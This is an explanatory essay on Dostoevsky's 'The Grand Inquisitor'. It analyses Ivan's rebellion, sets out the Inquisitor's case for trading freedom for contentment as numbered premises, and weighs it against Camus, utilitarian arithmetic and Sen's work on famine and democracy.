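# The Grand Inquisitor's argument that rulers should trade human freedom for contentment

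## What happens in the story of the Grand Inquisitor?

"The Grand Inquisitor" is a chapter of *The Brothers Karamazov*, the last novel by the Russian writer Fyodor Dostoevsky (1821–1881). The novel came out in a Moscow magazine in 1879 and 1880. In the chapter, Ivan Karamazov tells his younger brother a story he has made up, in which Christ briefly returns to earth in sixteenth-century Spain. A cardinal of the Inquisition, the Catholic Church's court against heresy, arrests Christ and argues at length that most people are better off without the freedom Christ left them. The cardinal wants a few rulers to make everyone else's moral decisions, feed them, and lie to them so that they stay happy. Readers still disagree about how strong his argument is, partly because some lose track of who is speaking, and to whom.

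### Two brothers in a tavern

Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (Project Gutenberg, 2009, translated by Constance Garnett) opens with the household of Fyodor Pavlovich Karamazov, a rich and dissolute landowner who has three sons by two wives and forgets about all of them. Ivan and Alexei (Alyosha for short) share a mother, who dies when Alyosha is three, and other people bring them up. Ivan grows into a reserved young man with a brilliant mind. Alyosha becomes a novice monk at the local monastery and devotes himself to Zosima, an old monk who is his spiritual adviser. Ivan tells the story of the Grand Inquisitor before the events of the main plot, the father's murder and the trial of the eldest brother, Dmitri.

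Ivan and Alyosha, the two younger brothers, hardly know each other when they sit down to talk in a noisy tavern in *The Brothers Make Friends*, a chapter available online from Standard Ebooks. Ivan, who is twenty-three, means to leave town the next day and wants his brother to know him first. He orders Alyosha soup, tea and the cherry jam he liked as a small boy, then turns to what he calls the eternal questions. He says young Russians argue in every tavern about God and immortality, and those who don't believe in God argue about socialism and remaking humanity, which he takes to be the same questions turned inside out. The cardinal in his story also talks about religion and government as if they were one subject. Ivan says he is willing to accept God but refuses to accept the world God made.

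Ivan gives his reason, the suffering of children, in the next chapter, "Rebellion". Alyosha replies that Christ has the right to forgive everything, because he gave his own innocent blood. Ivan has been wondering why his brother took so long to bring up Christ. He says he made up a poem about a year ago, and asks for ten minutes to tell it. The poem is in prose, and Ivan has never written it down. He says he has never written two lines of poetry in his life. Alyosha is the first person to hear it.

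### The poem

The chapter fills about twenty printed pages, and the full text is in *The Grand Inquisitor* from CCEL, an online library of Christian classics. Ivan begins by excusing himself for making Christ a character, pointing to medieval plays and monastery legends that did the same. His story is set in Seville during the worst years of the Inquisition. The day before it starts, the cardinal burns almost a hundred heretics in an auto-da-fé, a public ceremony for punishing heresy, in front of the king, the court and the whole city.

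Christ arrives quietly, and everyone recognises him. He walks through the crowd, gives sight to an old man blind since childhood, and meets a funeral on the cathedral steps. A girl of seven lies in an open white coffin, and her mother begs him to raise the child. He says "Maiden, arise", his only words in the story, and the girl sits up with a bunch of white roses in her hand.

The Inquisitor is passing at that moment. He is almost ninety, tall and upright, and he wears a coarse old monk's cassock instead of the robes he had on for the burnings. He sees the child rise, and his face darkens. He points a finger, and the guards take Christ. The crowd that was weeping over the miracle makes way for them and then bows to the ground before the old man. This first apparent evidence for the Inquisitor's low opinion of people is weak, because Ivan invented the crowd along with the cardinal, and he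 describes people whom the Inquisitor has cowed into obedience rather than people who have gladly given up their freedom.

That night the Inquisitor comes alone to the cell, carrying a light. He asks whether the prisoner is really Christ, then forbids him to answer. He says he will burn him tomorrow as the worst of heretics, and that the same people who kissed his feet today will rush to heap up the embers. Alyosha interrupts to ask whether the old man has the wrong prisoner. Ivan says Alyosha may think so if he likes, since what matters to Ivan is that the cardinal finally says aloud what he has thought in silence for ninety years.

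The speech that follows takes up most of the chapter. The Inquisitor tells Christ that he has no right to add anything to what he said of old. In the Inquisitor's account, Christ passed his authority to the Church, which has spent fifteen centuries undoing the harm he did by leaving people to decide between good and evil for themselves. Most people cannot bear that freedom, so the Church has taken it away in Christ's name while secretly following the devil who tempted him. The Inquisitor looks forward to a world where a hundred thousand unhappy guardians rule thousands of millions of happy people and keep the secret that there is nothing but death beyond the grave. He says that he too once lived in the desert on roots and locusts and hoped to be among the chosen few, but gave that up for the sake of the weak. He repeats the death sentence and closes with the Latin word *dixi*, "I have spoken".

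Ivan stops there, and the brothers argue. Only when Alyosha asks how the poem ends does Ivan describe the ending he "meant" to give it. The Inquisitor waits for an answer and would welcome even a bitter one. Christ silently kisses him on the lips. The old man shudders, opens the door and tells him to go and never come back, and Christ walks out into the dark streets. The Inquisitor doesn't carry out the sentence he has pronounced twice. Ivan says the kiss "glows in his heart", but the Inquisitor holds to his idea. Readers disagree about whether the kiss is a reply. A few minutes later Alyosha gets up and kisses Ivan in the same way, and Ivan, delighted, accuses him of plagiarism.

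### The three temptations

The Inquisitor bases his whole case on an episode in the Gospels of Matthew and Luke. After his baptism, Jesus fasts for forty days in the desert, where the devil urges him to turn stones into bread. The devil then tells him to throw himself from the top of the Temple in Jerusalem, since Scripture promises that angels will catch him. Finally, he offers Jesus all the kingdoms of the world if Jesus will kneel to him. Jesus refuses each time with a verse from Deuteronomy: man does not live by bread alone, nobody should put God to the test, and people should worship God only. The Inquisitor follows Matthew's order, while Luke places the kingdoms before the Temple.

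In the Gospels, the temptation in the wilderness is a test of Jesus's obedience to God, and neither Matthew nor Luke mentions human freedom. The Inquisitor turns it into a debate about how to govern. He says that all the wise men of the earth together could not have thought of three questions that contained so much of later history. By his account, bread would have made people grateful and obedient, and always afraid of losing it, but Christ refused because he did not want to buy obedience. Christ would not jump from the temple because he wanted people to believe freely, without being overawed by a miracle. He also refused the kingdoms of the world, with which he could have founded one universal state and ended war. The Inquisitor says the Church has since accepted what Christ declined.

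The Inquisitor's claim that Christ refused to leap from the Temple roof to protect human freedom is open to doubt as a reading of the Gospel. He himself admits that if Christ had taken a single step off the roof, he would have been tempting God, lost his faith and fallen to his death. That gives Christ a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the freedom of the people below. The claim also fits awkwardly with the fact that Christ has just healed a blind man and raised a dead child in front of a crowd. The Inquisitor sees this and uses it against him, arguing that anything Christ reveals now will come as a miracle and so encroach on the free faith he once valued above everything.

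### Freedom of conscience, contentment and paternalism

The Inquisitor proposes trading contentment for freedom of conscience, which means deciding for oneself what is good and evil and what to live for. A man whose family has always gone to the same church exercises this freedom when he works out whether he believes its teachings. He would still have it in a country without elections, and being able to buy more things would not give him more of it. The Inquisitor grants that nothing attracts people more than this freedom, but adds that nothing makes them suffer more.

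In return for their freedom, the Inquisitor offers people contentment, a "quiet humble happiness". He says they will have no reason to worry, because their rulers will decide for them. He compares them to chicks huddling up to a hen, and their hours off work to children's games. They will also be afraid of their rulers, trembling when the rulers are angry and laughing again at a sign from them, so their happiness will depend from hour to hour on their rulers' mood.

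Philosophers use the word "paternalism" for overriding or bypassing a person's own judgement for that person's good. A woman who throws out her husband's cigarettes to save his lungs is being paternalistic, but she isn't if she does it because she hates the smell. The Inquisitor's paternalism goes much further. His guardians will decide who may live with a wife or mistress and who may have children, permit certain sins and promise to bear the punishment, and settle every private question of conscience that people bring to them. They will also lie about whom they serve and about what comes after death, which makes their control harder to notice and resist than the wife's, since her husband can see that his cigarettes are gone and buy more.

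### Who is speaking

People often attribute lines from this chapter to Dostoevsky, such as the claim that nothing has ever been harder for human beings to bear than freedom. In the novel, the claim is the devil's, or the Inquisitor's paraphrase of what the devil meant, in a speech that Ivan makes up and recites. Readers tend to confuse the views of the devil, the Inquisitor, Ivan and Dostoevsky.

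The Inquisitor believes that most people are too weak for freedom and that he loves them better than Christ did. Alyosha guesses that the Inquisitor doesn't believe in God, and Ivan confirms it.

Ivan's own view is less clear. He warmly defends his cardinal as a man who loves humanity, suffers for it and has seen that millions will never be able to use their freedom. But when Alyosha asks in distress whether he sides with the Inquisitor, Ivan laughs and calls the story a senseless poem by a senseless student. He says he has no intention of joining the Jesuits, the Catholic order he treats as the Inquisitor's party, and only wants to live until he is thirty.

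Alyosha tells Ivan that the poem praises Jesus, although Ivan meant it to blame him. He also refuses to believe in the Inquisitor as a character. Real Inquisitors and Jesuits want power and property, he says, and nobody has ever seen the noble sufferers Ivan describes, who take on a curse for the good of mankind.

On 10 May 1879 Dostoevsky wrote to Nikolai Liubimov, the associate editor of the magazine, that this part of the novel was its culminating point and presented "extreme blasphemy". He said he was already preparing the refutation, which the dying Zosima would voice. On 11 June he wrote to Liubimov that Ivan, a sincere man, openly agrees with the Inquisitor's view of mankind. Dostoevsky meant the chapter as a warning against Russian socialists, who in his opinion held the same view and hid it. So although the character who attacks Christ is a Catholic cardinal, Dostoevsky was aiming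 at least as much at young atheists in Russia.

These letters are the best evidence of what Dostoevsky intended, but they need to be read with some care. In *Dostoevsky and Tolstoy*, Todd (2011), a scholar of Russian literature at Harvard, recalls Robert Belknap's point that a novelist's letters to his editor are their own, largely fictional genre. Dostoevsky was submitting a chapter that might well alarm the magazine's editors, so he had good reason to promise that an answer to it was coming. The letters also attribute to Ivan a firmer opinion than he admits to in the tavern.

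### From magazine to stand-alone text

The magazine was *The Russian Herald*, one of the "thick journals" that printed novels next to articles on history, science and economics (Todd 2014, *To be Continued*). Nearly every major Russian novel of the period first appeared in these journals. Writers rarely revised afterwards, perhaps because they did not want to face the censor twice, so the novel people read today is close to the one subscribers read in 1879.

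Those subscribers got it in instalments, which Todd lists by month. "Rebellion" appeared in May 1879, "The Grand Inquisitor" in June, and Zosima's life and teachings in August, with nothing in July. Dostoevsky had planned a shorter wait. In his May letter he promised the refutation for June, and in his June letter he promised Zosima's chapters for July. Todd reports that he cared a good deal about this sequence, and that he was upset when the typesetter set the Inquisitor chapter as one unbroken passage, because he had wanted it in sections. Todd thinks the missing breaks make Ivan's argument harder to follow and help explain why some critics have found it less than coherent.

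The first readers had a month to think about the tortured children before they read about the Inquisitor, and two more months before they read Zosima's reply. Many later readers have read only the Inquisitor chapter, which publishers often issue as a small book and CCEL hosts as a separate web page. They miss Ivan's explanation of what drove him to invent the cardinal, which comes just before the chapter, and the reply Dostoevsky wrote for Zosima, which comes later.

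## How does Ivan's protest against suffering lead to the Inquisitor?

In "Rebellion", the chapter before "The Grand Inquisitor", Ivan argues that no future happiness could make up for the torture of one child. Yet a few pages later he defends an Inquisitor who burns people to death and claims to be making everyone else happy.

### Loving people at a distance

Ivan begins by confessing that he has never understood how anyone can love his neighbours, though one might love people who are far away. He mentions Saint John the Merciful, who took a frozen beggar into his bed and breathed into the man's diseased mouth, and he is convinced that the saint was forcing himself. Ivan thinks we can love a man only until he shows his face. He says a benefactor may accept that a poor man is hungry, but will stop helping if the man claims to suffer for an idea and doesn't have the right sort of face for it.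 Ivan thinks beggars should stay out of sight and ask for money through the newspapers.

Alyosha answers that Zosima has also said a face can get in the way of love for people with little practice at loving. But Alyosha says there is a great deal of love in mankind, some of it almost like Christ's. Ivan replies that he has never come across it, and that Christ could love like that because he was God.

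The Inquisitor loves people in the way Ivan describes, from a distance. He talks about the weak by the million, calls them vile, and never mentions one of them by name. When he sees a particular child, the girl Christ has just raised from the dead, his face darkens and he orders Christ's arrest. A ruler can keep up this kind of love for decades because he seldom has to meet the people he loves.

### The children

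Ivan limits his argument to the suffering of children, although he thinks this cuts it to a tenth of its size. He says people can love children at close quarters, even dirty or ugly ones. He also argues that adults have "eaten the apple" and know good and evil, which is some compensation for their suffering, whereas small children have done nothing.

Ivan collects his cases from newspapers, books and conversation. Turkish soldiers in Bulgaria make a baby laugh and then shoot it in the face in front of its mother. An educated man beats his seven-year-old daughter with a birch rod and is glad that it has twigs on it, because they will sting more. A jury acquits him, and the public cheers. The parents of a girl of five shut her in an outhouse all night in the frost and smear her face with excrement because she didn't wake up and ask to be taken to the toilet. She beats her chest with her fist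 and prays to "dear, kind God". In the days of serfdom, a general sets his hounds on a boy of eight who has hurt the paw of his favourite dog with a stone, and makes the boy's mother watch.

Ivan saw none of this himself. He knows of the children mostly from print, which is also how he would prefer to encounter beggars. Lisowska, in *Ivan Karamazov's rebellion in Albert Camus' and Karl Jaspers' interpretations*, describes his rebellion as highly abstract and theoretical. That description fits his reasoning better than it fits the cases, which he recounts in sickening detail.

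Ivan asks Alyosha what the general deserved. Alyosha murmurs, "To be shot," then immediately says that this was absurd. Ivan is delighted to have drawn the answer out of him. Alyosha hasn't agreed to hurt anyone innocent, since the general is guilty, but a few minutes of pity for a child have made even someone as gentle as Alyosha want a man dead.

### The ticket

Ivan has already said that he accepts God, and he also accepts that one day there will be an eternal harmony in which everybody understands what the suffering was for. He even admits that when he sees the boy's mother embrace the general, he may cry out with the rest that God is just. But he can't see why children should have to suffer for that harmony.

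Ivan goes through the usual answers. Some people say that nobody could know good from evil without such things, but he thinks all the knowledge in the world isn't worth the girl's prayer. Others say that people share one another's guilt. He can accept this about adults, but not about a child and its father's crimes. A joker might say that the boy would have grown up and sinned, but Ivan replies that he did not grow up, because the dogs tore him to pieces at eight. Sending the torturers to hell would not help, since the children have already suffered, and he doesn't see how there can be harmony if there is a hell. He says the mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but has no right to forgive him for what her son went through, even if her son were to forgive him.

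For Ivan, then, nothing that happens later can make up for the suffering, and he refuses to benefit from it. He would rather keep his indignation, he says, "even if I were wrong", and he "most respectfully" returns his entrance ticket to God. A believer can't answer him by promising that everything will turn out well, because Ivan already assumes that it will and objects to the suffering required to get there.

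Ivan then asks Alyosha to imagine designing human destiny to make people happy in the end and give them peace and rest, when the only way to do it is to torture to death one small creature, such as the girl in the outhouse. Would he agree to be the architect? Alyosha says no. Ivan asks whether the people he was building for would agree to be happy on those terms, and stay happy for ever. Alyosha can't believe they would.

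Alyosha's refusal to be the architect has a drawback he doesn't acknowledge. The children Ivan describes suffer in the world as it is, and nobody gets universal happiness in exchange. An architect who refuses saves one child but leaves all the others suffering. Ivan's returning his ticket doesn't help the girl in the outhouse either. Someone who cared about her could well feel that refusing was not enough, and that a person who finds God's arrangements intolerable ought to try to improve them.

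### The man who turned back

Ivan tells the doubtful Alyosha that the Inquisitor, who had loved humanity all his life, went into the desert to make himself free and perfect. Then he saw that reaching perfection himself was no great moral blessedness if God had created millions of others as a kind of mockery, with a freedom they would never be able to use. So he turned back, Ivan says, and joined "the clever people".

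The Inquisitor's reasons are very like Ivan's. Ivan won't enter a harmony that depends on children's suffering, and the Inquisitor won't take his place among the saved while the weak fail. The Inquisitor asks Christ whether the weak millions are to exist only for the sake of the great and strong. Ivan similarly objects that his sufferings are to "manure the soil" for somebody else's happiness. Ivan says he gives up harmony out of love for humanity, and he describes the Inquisitor as moved by an "incurable love of humanity". Ivan also demands justice on earth, not in some remote time and place. The Inquisitor believes there is nothing after death, so he can provide justice only on earth.

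Even Ivan's preference for children reappears in the Inquisitor's plan. The guardians will take on the knowledge of good and evil, and everyone else will be a happy infant who has known no sin. The Inquisitor means to turn adults, whom Ivan cannot love, into children, the only people he can love.

Ivan never says that the poem follows from his argument. He made it up long before the conversation in the tavern, and it doesn't answer Alyosha's claim that Christ has the right to forgive everything. Instead, the Inquisitor makes a different charge, that Christ asked too much of people. The evidence for a link is therefore how closely the two chapters match and how eagerly Ivan defends the Inquisitor's motives.

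### The hundred heretics

Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to be the architect of a world that gave people peace, rest and happiness if it required torturing one child to death, and Alyosha refuses. The Inquisitor has accepted this role, since he promises people the same things and has just burned almost a hundred heretics.

The Inquisitor might reply that the heretics are adults, whom Ivan left out of his argument. Ivan does say of adults, "the devil take them all", but he also says that he chose the children only to make his case clearer, and that the whole earth is soaked with other people's tears. The Inquisitor is also badly placed to make this reply, because he thinks nearly everyone is a child and asks how a weak soul can be to blame for failing to bear what the strong have borne. By that reasoning, the weak people he burns aren't to blame either. He can't really think that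 they have offended God, since he doesn't believe in God.

The Inquisitor has a better defence: he is a ruler, not a creator. God, as Ivan pictures him, made the world and decided how much suffering harmony would require. The Inquisitor found people already killing one another over which god to worship, and he could claim that a hundred deaths prevent many thousands. Plenty of people accept this kind of reasoning from generals. But Ivan allows for it in his test by stipulating that the torture is "essential and inevitable" and that everyone will be happy in the end. Alyosha still says no, and Ivan plainly thinks this is the right answer.

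Ivan also asked whether the people who benefit would agree to the terms. The Inquisitor seems to think so, because he boasts that the crowd will rush to heap up the embers. But the crowd believes the fires serve God and doesn't know what its rulers really think. It has never had to answer Ivan's question, and the Inquisitor won't learn its answer as long as he keeps lying.

Under the Inquisitor's plan, many people must also wait for happiness. He says the earth "has yet much to suffer" before he and his allies triumph and can plan the happiness of mankind, and he expects a thousand years of agony while people try to manage without the Church. Everyone who lives and dies in that time will have suffered for the sake of strangers in the future, which is what Ivan said he wouldn't accept from God.

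The Inquisitor's project therefore breaks the rule Ivan lays down in "Rebellion", that no one may buy happiness with the suffering of the innocent, although it starts from the same pity. As long as Ivan only hands back his ticket, he can keep both the pity and the rule. If he had guards, prisons and a plan for the world, he would keep finding reasons, out of pity, to hurt a few people for the good of the rest. Sooner or later he would have to choose between the two, as the Inquisitor has done by giving up the rule. Ivan may partly see this. He calls the Inquisitor an "accursed old man" who loves mankind obstinately in his own way, and he says that correcting Christ's work is "no business of mine".

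### How Camus gets from refusing to ruling

In *The Rebel* (1951), the French novelist and philosopher Albert Camus asks why people who revolt against injustice so often become tyrants, and he treats Ivan as a turning point. Camus says earlier literary rebels sided with evil against God, whereas Ivan sides with mankind and puts God on trial in the name of justice. Camus thinks "even if I were wrong" is the most profound thing Ivan says, because it means he would refuse salvation even if Christianity were true. Ivan also refuses to be saved while others are damned, and Camus sums up the result as "Everyone or No One".

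According to Camus, Ivan himself goes no further than this. His revolt "remains completely moral" because he doesn't want to reform anything. But Ivan also thinks that without immortality there is no virtue, and so everything is permitted. Once rebels accept this and move from ethics to politics, they want to rebuild the world and have no principle to stop them. "The first step is to conquer and rule," Camus writes. Happiness and any proof of their right to rule are left for later. Camus calls these people the Grand Inquisitors. He doesn't say why they have to use force on people who would rather be left alone, but his formula suggests that someone who insists on saving everyone can't let anybody opt out.

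Camus finds a real example in Louis de Saint-Just, a young leader of the French Revolution who argued for the execution of Louis XVI. Saint-Just called it "a frightful thing to torment the people" and hoped for courts that would look for weakness rather than guilt in a culprit. He also believed that good laws would make everybody virtuous. When people went on disagreeing, he blamed factions and demanded their deaths, and Camus writes that he came to count anyone who opposed the republic on any detail as a traitor. His career is good evidence that a man can hate cruelty and still run a terror, but it is weaker evidence about the Inquisitor. Saint-Just killed people for falling short of his very high opinion of human nature, while the Inquisitor has a very low opinion of it.

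Camus also gets the end of the story wrong. He leaves out Christ's kiss and writes that the prisoner has been executed and that the Inquisitors now reign alone. In Ivan's version, the Inquisitor lets Christ go. The mistake suits Camus's argument because his Inquisitors never hesitate, but it doesn't ruin the argument, since Ivan says that the old man holds to his idea afterwards.

Camus does not think that every revolt has to end like this. Near the end of the book, he says that rebels betray their own beginnings when they kill freedom to establish justice, because people who aren't free can no longer protest when justice fails to arrive. He allows that the end may justify the means, but says that the means must also justify the end. He argues that rebels who can't be certain of reaching their goal have no right to sacrifice anyone but themselves. The Inquisitor believes that he has sacrificed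 himself, but he has also sacrificed a hundred heretics. Anyone in his Seville who talked as Ivan does in the tavern would go to the stake, unless the clever people recruited him.

### Ivan's rebellion without the Inquisitor

González Vallejos (2026), in *La rebelión de Iván Karamázov*, argues that Ivan's protest does not lead to the Inquisitor. He thinks critics have confused Ivan's doctrine, that everything is permitted if God does not exist, with his rebellion, which is his refusal to enter a harmony that requires innocent people to suffer. The Inquisitor tries to take God's place by accepting the devil's offer of the kingdoms of the world, but Ivan's rebellion has no such aim. Ivan hands back his ticket to the harmony because he would rather have nothing than accept an unjust world, and González Vallejos sees this as moral honesty and a kind of self-sacrifice. He attributes the crimes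 to the doctrine, which the murderer of Ivan's father later quotes back to Ivan.

He adds that if innocent suffering had a rational explanation, God would have to be a great utilitarian, willing to tolerate serious injustice for the sake of universal harmony. That description fits the Inquisitor very well, so on this reading the Inquisitor has more in common with the God Ivan rejects than with Ivan.

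This argument is logically hard to fault. Ivan's protest needs a justice that binds even God, and if everything is permitted, there is no such justice. Argument alone could not lead from Ivan returning his ticket to the Inquisitor burning heretics. Camus would partly agree, since he also says that Ivan wants to reform nothing. But Camus thinks a revolt like Ivan's eventually arrives at the doctrine that everything is permitted, while González Vallejos treats that doctrine as a separate idea.

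The novel partly supports Camus. Ivan voices the protest and the doctrine in a single conversation, and a few minutes after finishing the poem he tells Alyosha that he won't renounce the formula "all is lawful". He also invented the Inquisitor and made him sympathetic. The two ideas may be separate in theory, but Ivan can't keep them apart, and González Vallejos himself attributes Ivan's later breakdown to the conflict between them.

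## What exactly does the Inquisitor argue?

Ivan insists that his Inquisitor loves mankind, which may explain the old man's views but doesn't show that they are right. The speech is hard to judge because it follows the order of the three temptations. The Inquisitor starts with bread, breaks off to talk about worship, returns to bread, and describes human weakness again each time.

### The argument in ten steps

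In a more logical order, the argument that Dostoyevsky gives him has ten premises and a conclusion.

1. Christ left people to settle moral questions for themselves. Everyone must "decide for himself what is good and what is evil".
2. Most people are too weak for this, and nature made them so. "Man is weaker and baser by nature than Thou hast believed him!"
3. Having to decide makes them suffer. The Inquisitor says of freedom of conscience that "nothing is a greater cause of suffering".
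4. They would rather have peace of mind. "Man prefers peace, and even death, to freedom of choice".
5. While they are free, they fight over religion. "For the sake of common worship they've slain each other with the sword."
6. While they are free, they also go hungry, because "freedom and bread enough for all are inconceivable together".
7. No life after death will make up for any of this. Beyond the grave people "will find nothing but death".
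8. Someone who loves people asks of them only what they can manage. "Respecting him less, Thou wouldst have asked less of him."
9. A few strong people can take over everyone else's freedom and keep them fed, united and content. The guardians "are ready to endure the freedom which they have found so dreadful".
10. They can do this only if everyone else thinks they serve Christ. "We shall be forced to lie."

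The Inquisitor concludes that the few should take freedom of conscience away from the rest and keep their reasons secret. He calls these few "those who have corrected Thy work".

The Inquisitor's argument depends on people being weak "by nature". If poverty or bad schooling made them weak, the obvious remedy would be to feed and teach them until they could manage, and nobody would need permanent guardians. He calls people children, but he doesn't expect them to grow up. He also moves from what the guardians can do to what they should do without arguing for it. The closest he comes to an argument is reminding Christ that he gave the Church "the right to bind and to unbind". It is odd for him to rely on Christ's authority, since he has sided with the devil.

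The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Fyodor Dostoevsky’s The Grand Inquisitor* reduces the speech to six premises. In its version, the weak go to hell whatever happens, and the Church at least gives them some happiness on earth first. The Inquisitor can't mean this, because he doesn't expect anyone to have an afterlife. If heaven did exist, and the guardians' rule kept even a few people out of it, no amount of contentment on earth could make up for their loss. But the Inquisitor says that if there were another world, "it certainly would not be for such as they", meaning the weak.

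### Four complaints about freedom

The ten premises support four separate complaints, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

The Inquisitor argues that freedom makes people miserable. For example, a woman who lies awake wondering whether to forgive her father would sleep better if someone she trusted told her the answer. He also thinks Christ's way is unfair because it suits a few strong people and abandons the rest. He argues that freedom threatens peace because people can't bear to worship alone, so they try to make everybody else worship the same thing. He thinks even Genghis Khan was unconsciously seeking this unity, and he expects people to go on killing for it after they stop believing in gods. His complaint about material need is that free people can't share their bread with one another. He admits that they bake it themselves and that the guardians will only take it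 from them and hand it back.

| Complaint | Premises it rests on | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 | Most people cope with freedom, or there is a heaven to lose |
| Fairness | 1, 2, 8, 9 (and 3, if there is no heaven) | Most people can do what Christ asks, or he forgives those who can't |
| Peace | 5, 9 | People of different faiths can live together |
| Material need | 6, 9 | Free people can feed everyone |

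The complaints about happiness and fairness depend on most people being weak, so good evidence that ordinary people cope with freedom would defeat both. The other two would survive, because people who cope with freedom can still kill each other over religion or refuse to share their food. If there were a heaven, the complaint about happiness would be much weaker, but the complaint about fairness would be stronger, because the weak would be missing out on heaven as well as peace of mind. All four complaints fail if the guardians can't do what the Inquisitor says they can.

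The complaints about peace and material need don't establish his conclusion either. A government can punish people who kill for their religion, and store grain for bad years, without telling anyone what to believe. The Inquisitor would say that people will go on fighting until they all worship the same thing, but Catholics and Protestants live next door to each other in most German towns, although their ancestors fought religious wars for decades. He also uses the violence he says he would end. He imagines warring believers telling each other to "come and worship ours, or we will kill you", and he has just had almost a hundred heretics burned.

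The Inquisitor thinks a ruler can hold people more strongly through their consciences than through bread. A man will "cast away Thy bread and follow after him who has ensnared his conscience", he says, and he concedes that Christ was right about this.

### Does Christ save only the strong?

The Inquisitor's complaint about fairness, that Christ cares "only for the tens of thousands of the great and strong", is harder to dismiss than his complaint about happiness, which someone can reject if they think freedom is worth any amount of unhappiness.

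If a teacher sets an exam that she knows only three of her thirty pupils can pass, and expels the rest, the pupils who fail have a complaint, even if the exam is excellent and the three learn a lot from it. She knew what they could do, they didn't choose to be less able, and she attached a severe penalty to failure. If failing did them no harm, they would have little to complain about, so the Inquisitor has to say what the weak lose by failing.

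The Inquisitor gives two conflicting accounts of what the weak lose. In Christian terms, they lose heaven. In his own terms there is no heaven, so the only advantage the strong have is a free and upright life before death. That may still be unfair, but he then has to show that the weak are miserable on earth, which makes his complaint about fairness depend on his complaint about happiness. The complaint about fairness works best as a question to a believer. If salvation depends on using freedom well, why did God give freedom to people who can't use it?

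A believer can answer that Christ doesn't expel anyone for failing, and Ivan himself supplies some evidence. Before he starts his own poem, he tells Alyosha about an old religious poem, translated from Greek, in which the Virgin Mary visits hell and begs God to have mercy on everyone there. God points to the nails in her son's hands and feet and asks how he can forgive the men who tormented him. She has all the saints and angels pray with her, and God gives the sinners a rest from their suffering every year from Good Friday to Trinity Day. The Inquisitor never mentions such mercy. The only forgiveness in his speech comes from the guardians, and he knows it is a fraud. But the old poem only partly answers the charge of unfairness, because the rest lasts less than two months a year and, in a detail that strikes Ivan, "God forgets" the sinners who sink to the bottom of a burning lake.

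Even if Christ asked too much, the Inquisitor's remedy doesn't follow. A teacher whose exam is too hard can make it easier, offer a different one or give the pupils more help, but she has no reason to stop the able pupils from taking it. Under the Inquisitor, people strong enough for freedom can join the guardians or risk the stake, and he never explains why fairness to the weak requires this. At most, he has a case for sheltering people who ask for shelter. Alyosha chooses something like this when he puts himself under Zosima's guidance, but unlike the Inquisitor's subjects, he knows who is guiding him and can leave the monastery.

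The Inquisitor also replaces one elite with another of roughly the same size, since Christ has tens of thousands and the Inquisitor has a hundred thousand. He would reply that his elite suffers so that the weak can benefit, which counts in his favour if only contentment matters. But he blames Christ for showing man "so much respect", and he offers the weak an easier life because he has a very low opinion of them. People can resent being treated this way even when it saves them trouble, as old people often do when their grown-up children answer the doctor's questions for them.

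### The Inquisitor's sum

The Inquisitor promises a world of "thousands of millions of happy babes, and a hundred thousand sufferers". If "thousands of millions" means two thousand million, there will be 20,000 happy people for every unhappy guardian. Suppose each happy person gains one unit of happiness from the arrangement. The world as a whole would be worse off only if the guardians lost more than 20,000 units each on average, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that unhappy.

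But he needs to know how much happier people will be than they would have been free. If the gain is only a hundredth of a unit each, a guardian can lose no more than 200 units. If people would be a hundredth of a unit happier free, the plan loses 20 million units before anyone counts the guardians' suffering. Because the sum includes so many people, a very small mistake about their happiness can turn a huge benefit into a huge loss.

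The Inquisitor also leaves the people he burns out of his argument. Ivan says there were fires in Seville every day, and that one especially grand one killed almost a hundred heretics. The Inquisitor predicts that free thought and science will lead the fiercest people to destroy themselves and weaker rebels to destroy one another, after which "the rest" will crawl to the guardians. His happy millions are therefore the survivors and their descendants.

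Counting the burned would hardly change the total, because at that rate the fires would kill about 36,000 people a year, compared with two billion. Anyone who thinks these deaths should decide the matter has to rely on Ivan's objection about the tortured child rather than on comparing totals.

The Inquisitor counts only how people feel, so he gives no weight to their interest in not being deceived. Suppose a man has a second family in another city, and his wife dies without finding out. She felt happily married all her life, but few people would want to change places with her. If being deceived makes a life worse even when the person never notices, the rulers do some harm to everyone they rule. The results might or might not justify the lie, but that harm should be counted in deciding.

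He also never considers the risk that he is wrong. Suppose his rule will make people one unit happier if he is right about them and one unit unhappier if he is wrong. He should then be more than 50 per cent sure before he starts. If being wrong would make them ten units unhappier, he needs to be about 91 per cent sure. A mistake could easily do that much harm, because nobody outside the guardians would know enough to point it out.

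Ivan gives another reason for doubt when he defends the Inquisitor's motives. He asks Alyosha to suppose that one sincere man leads an army "filled with the lust of power", and says that one such man would be enough to make a tragedy. But the Inquisitor's world would need more than one sincere ruler, because the other 99,999 guardians would be giving out the bread.

### Can free people feed themselves?

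The Inquisitor's claim about bread is the easiest of his premises to check against history. He says that no science will feed people "so long as they remain free", and that they will eventually beg, "Make us your slaves, but feed us."

The economist Amartya Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, made almost the opposite claim, that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Droughts and floods hit all kinds of countries, but Sen thinks that a government can easily prevent famine if it tries, for example by giving poor people paid work so that they can buy food, and that a government facing elections and critical newspapers has to try. As a child he saw the Indian famine of 1943, under British rule, and he says that famines "disappeared suddenly" once India had a free press and competing parties. China was doing much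 better economically than India in many ways, but nearly 30 million people died there in the famine of 1958–61, while the government kept to its disastrous policies for three years with no opposition party or newspaper able to criticise them.

Sen writes about votes and newspapers rather than freedom of conscience, so the test isn't perfect. But people who protest about hunger have to decide for themselves that their rulers are doing wrong, and the guardians mean to make such decisions for them.

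The Inquisitor might say that his guardians would hear of any hunger because people will bring them all their secrets. But frightened people don't always tell their rulers the truth, and rulers who hear it may do nothing. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes the Chinese leader Mao Zedong's admission after China's famine: "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

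Some people argue that authoritarian governments make their countries richer faster, and point to Singapore and South Korea. Sen answers that Botswana, a democracy, had one of the best growth records in the world, and that statistical studies from the 1990s, taken together, show no clear link either way. But even if authoritarian governments had some advantage, it would not prove the Inquisitor's claim that people can't have both freedom and enough bread.

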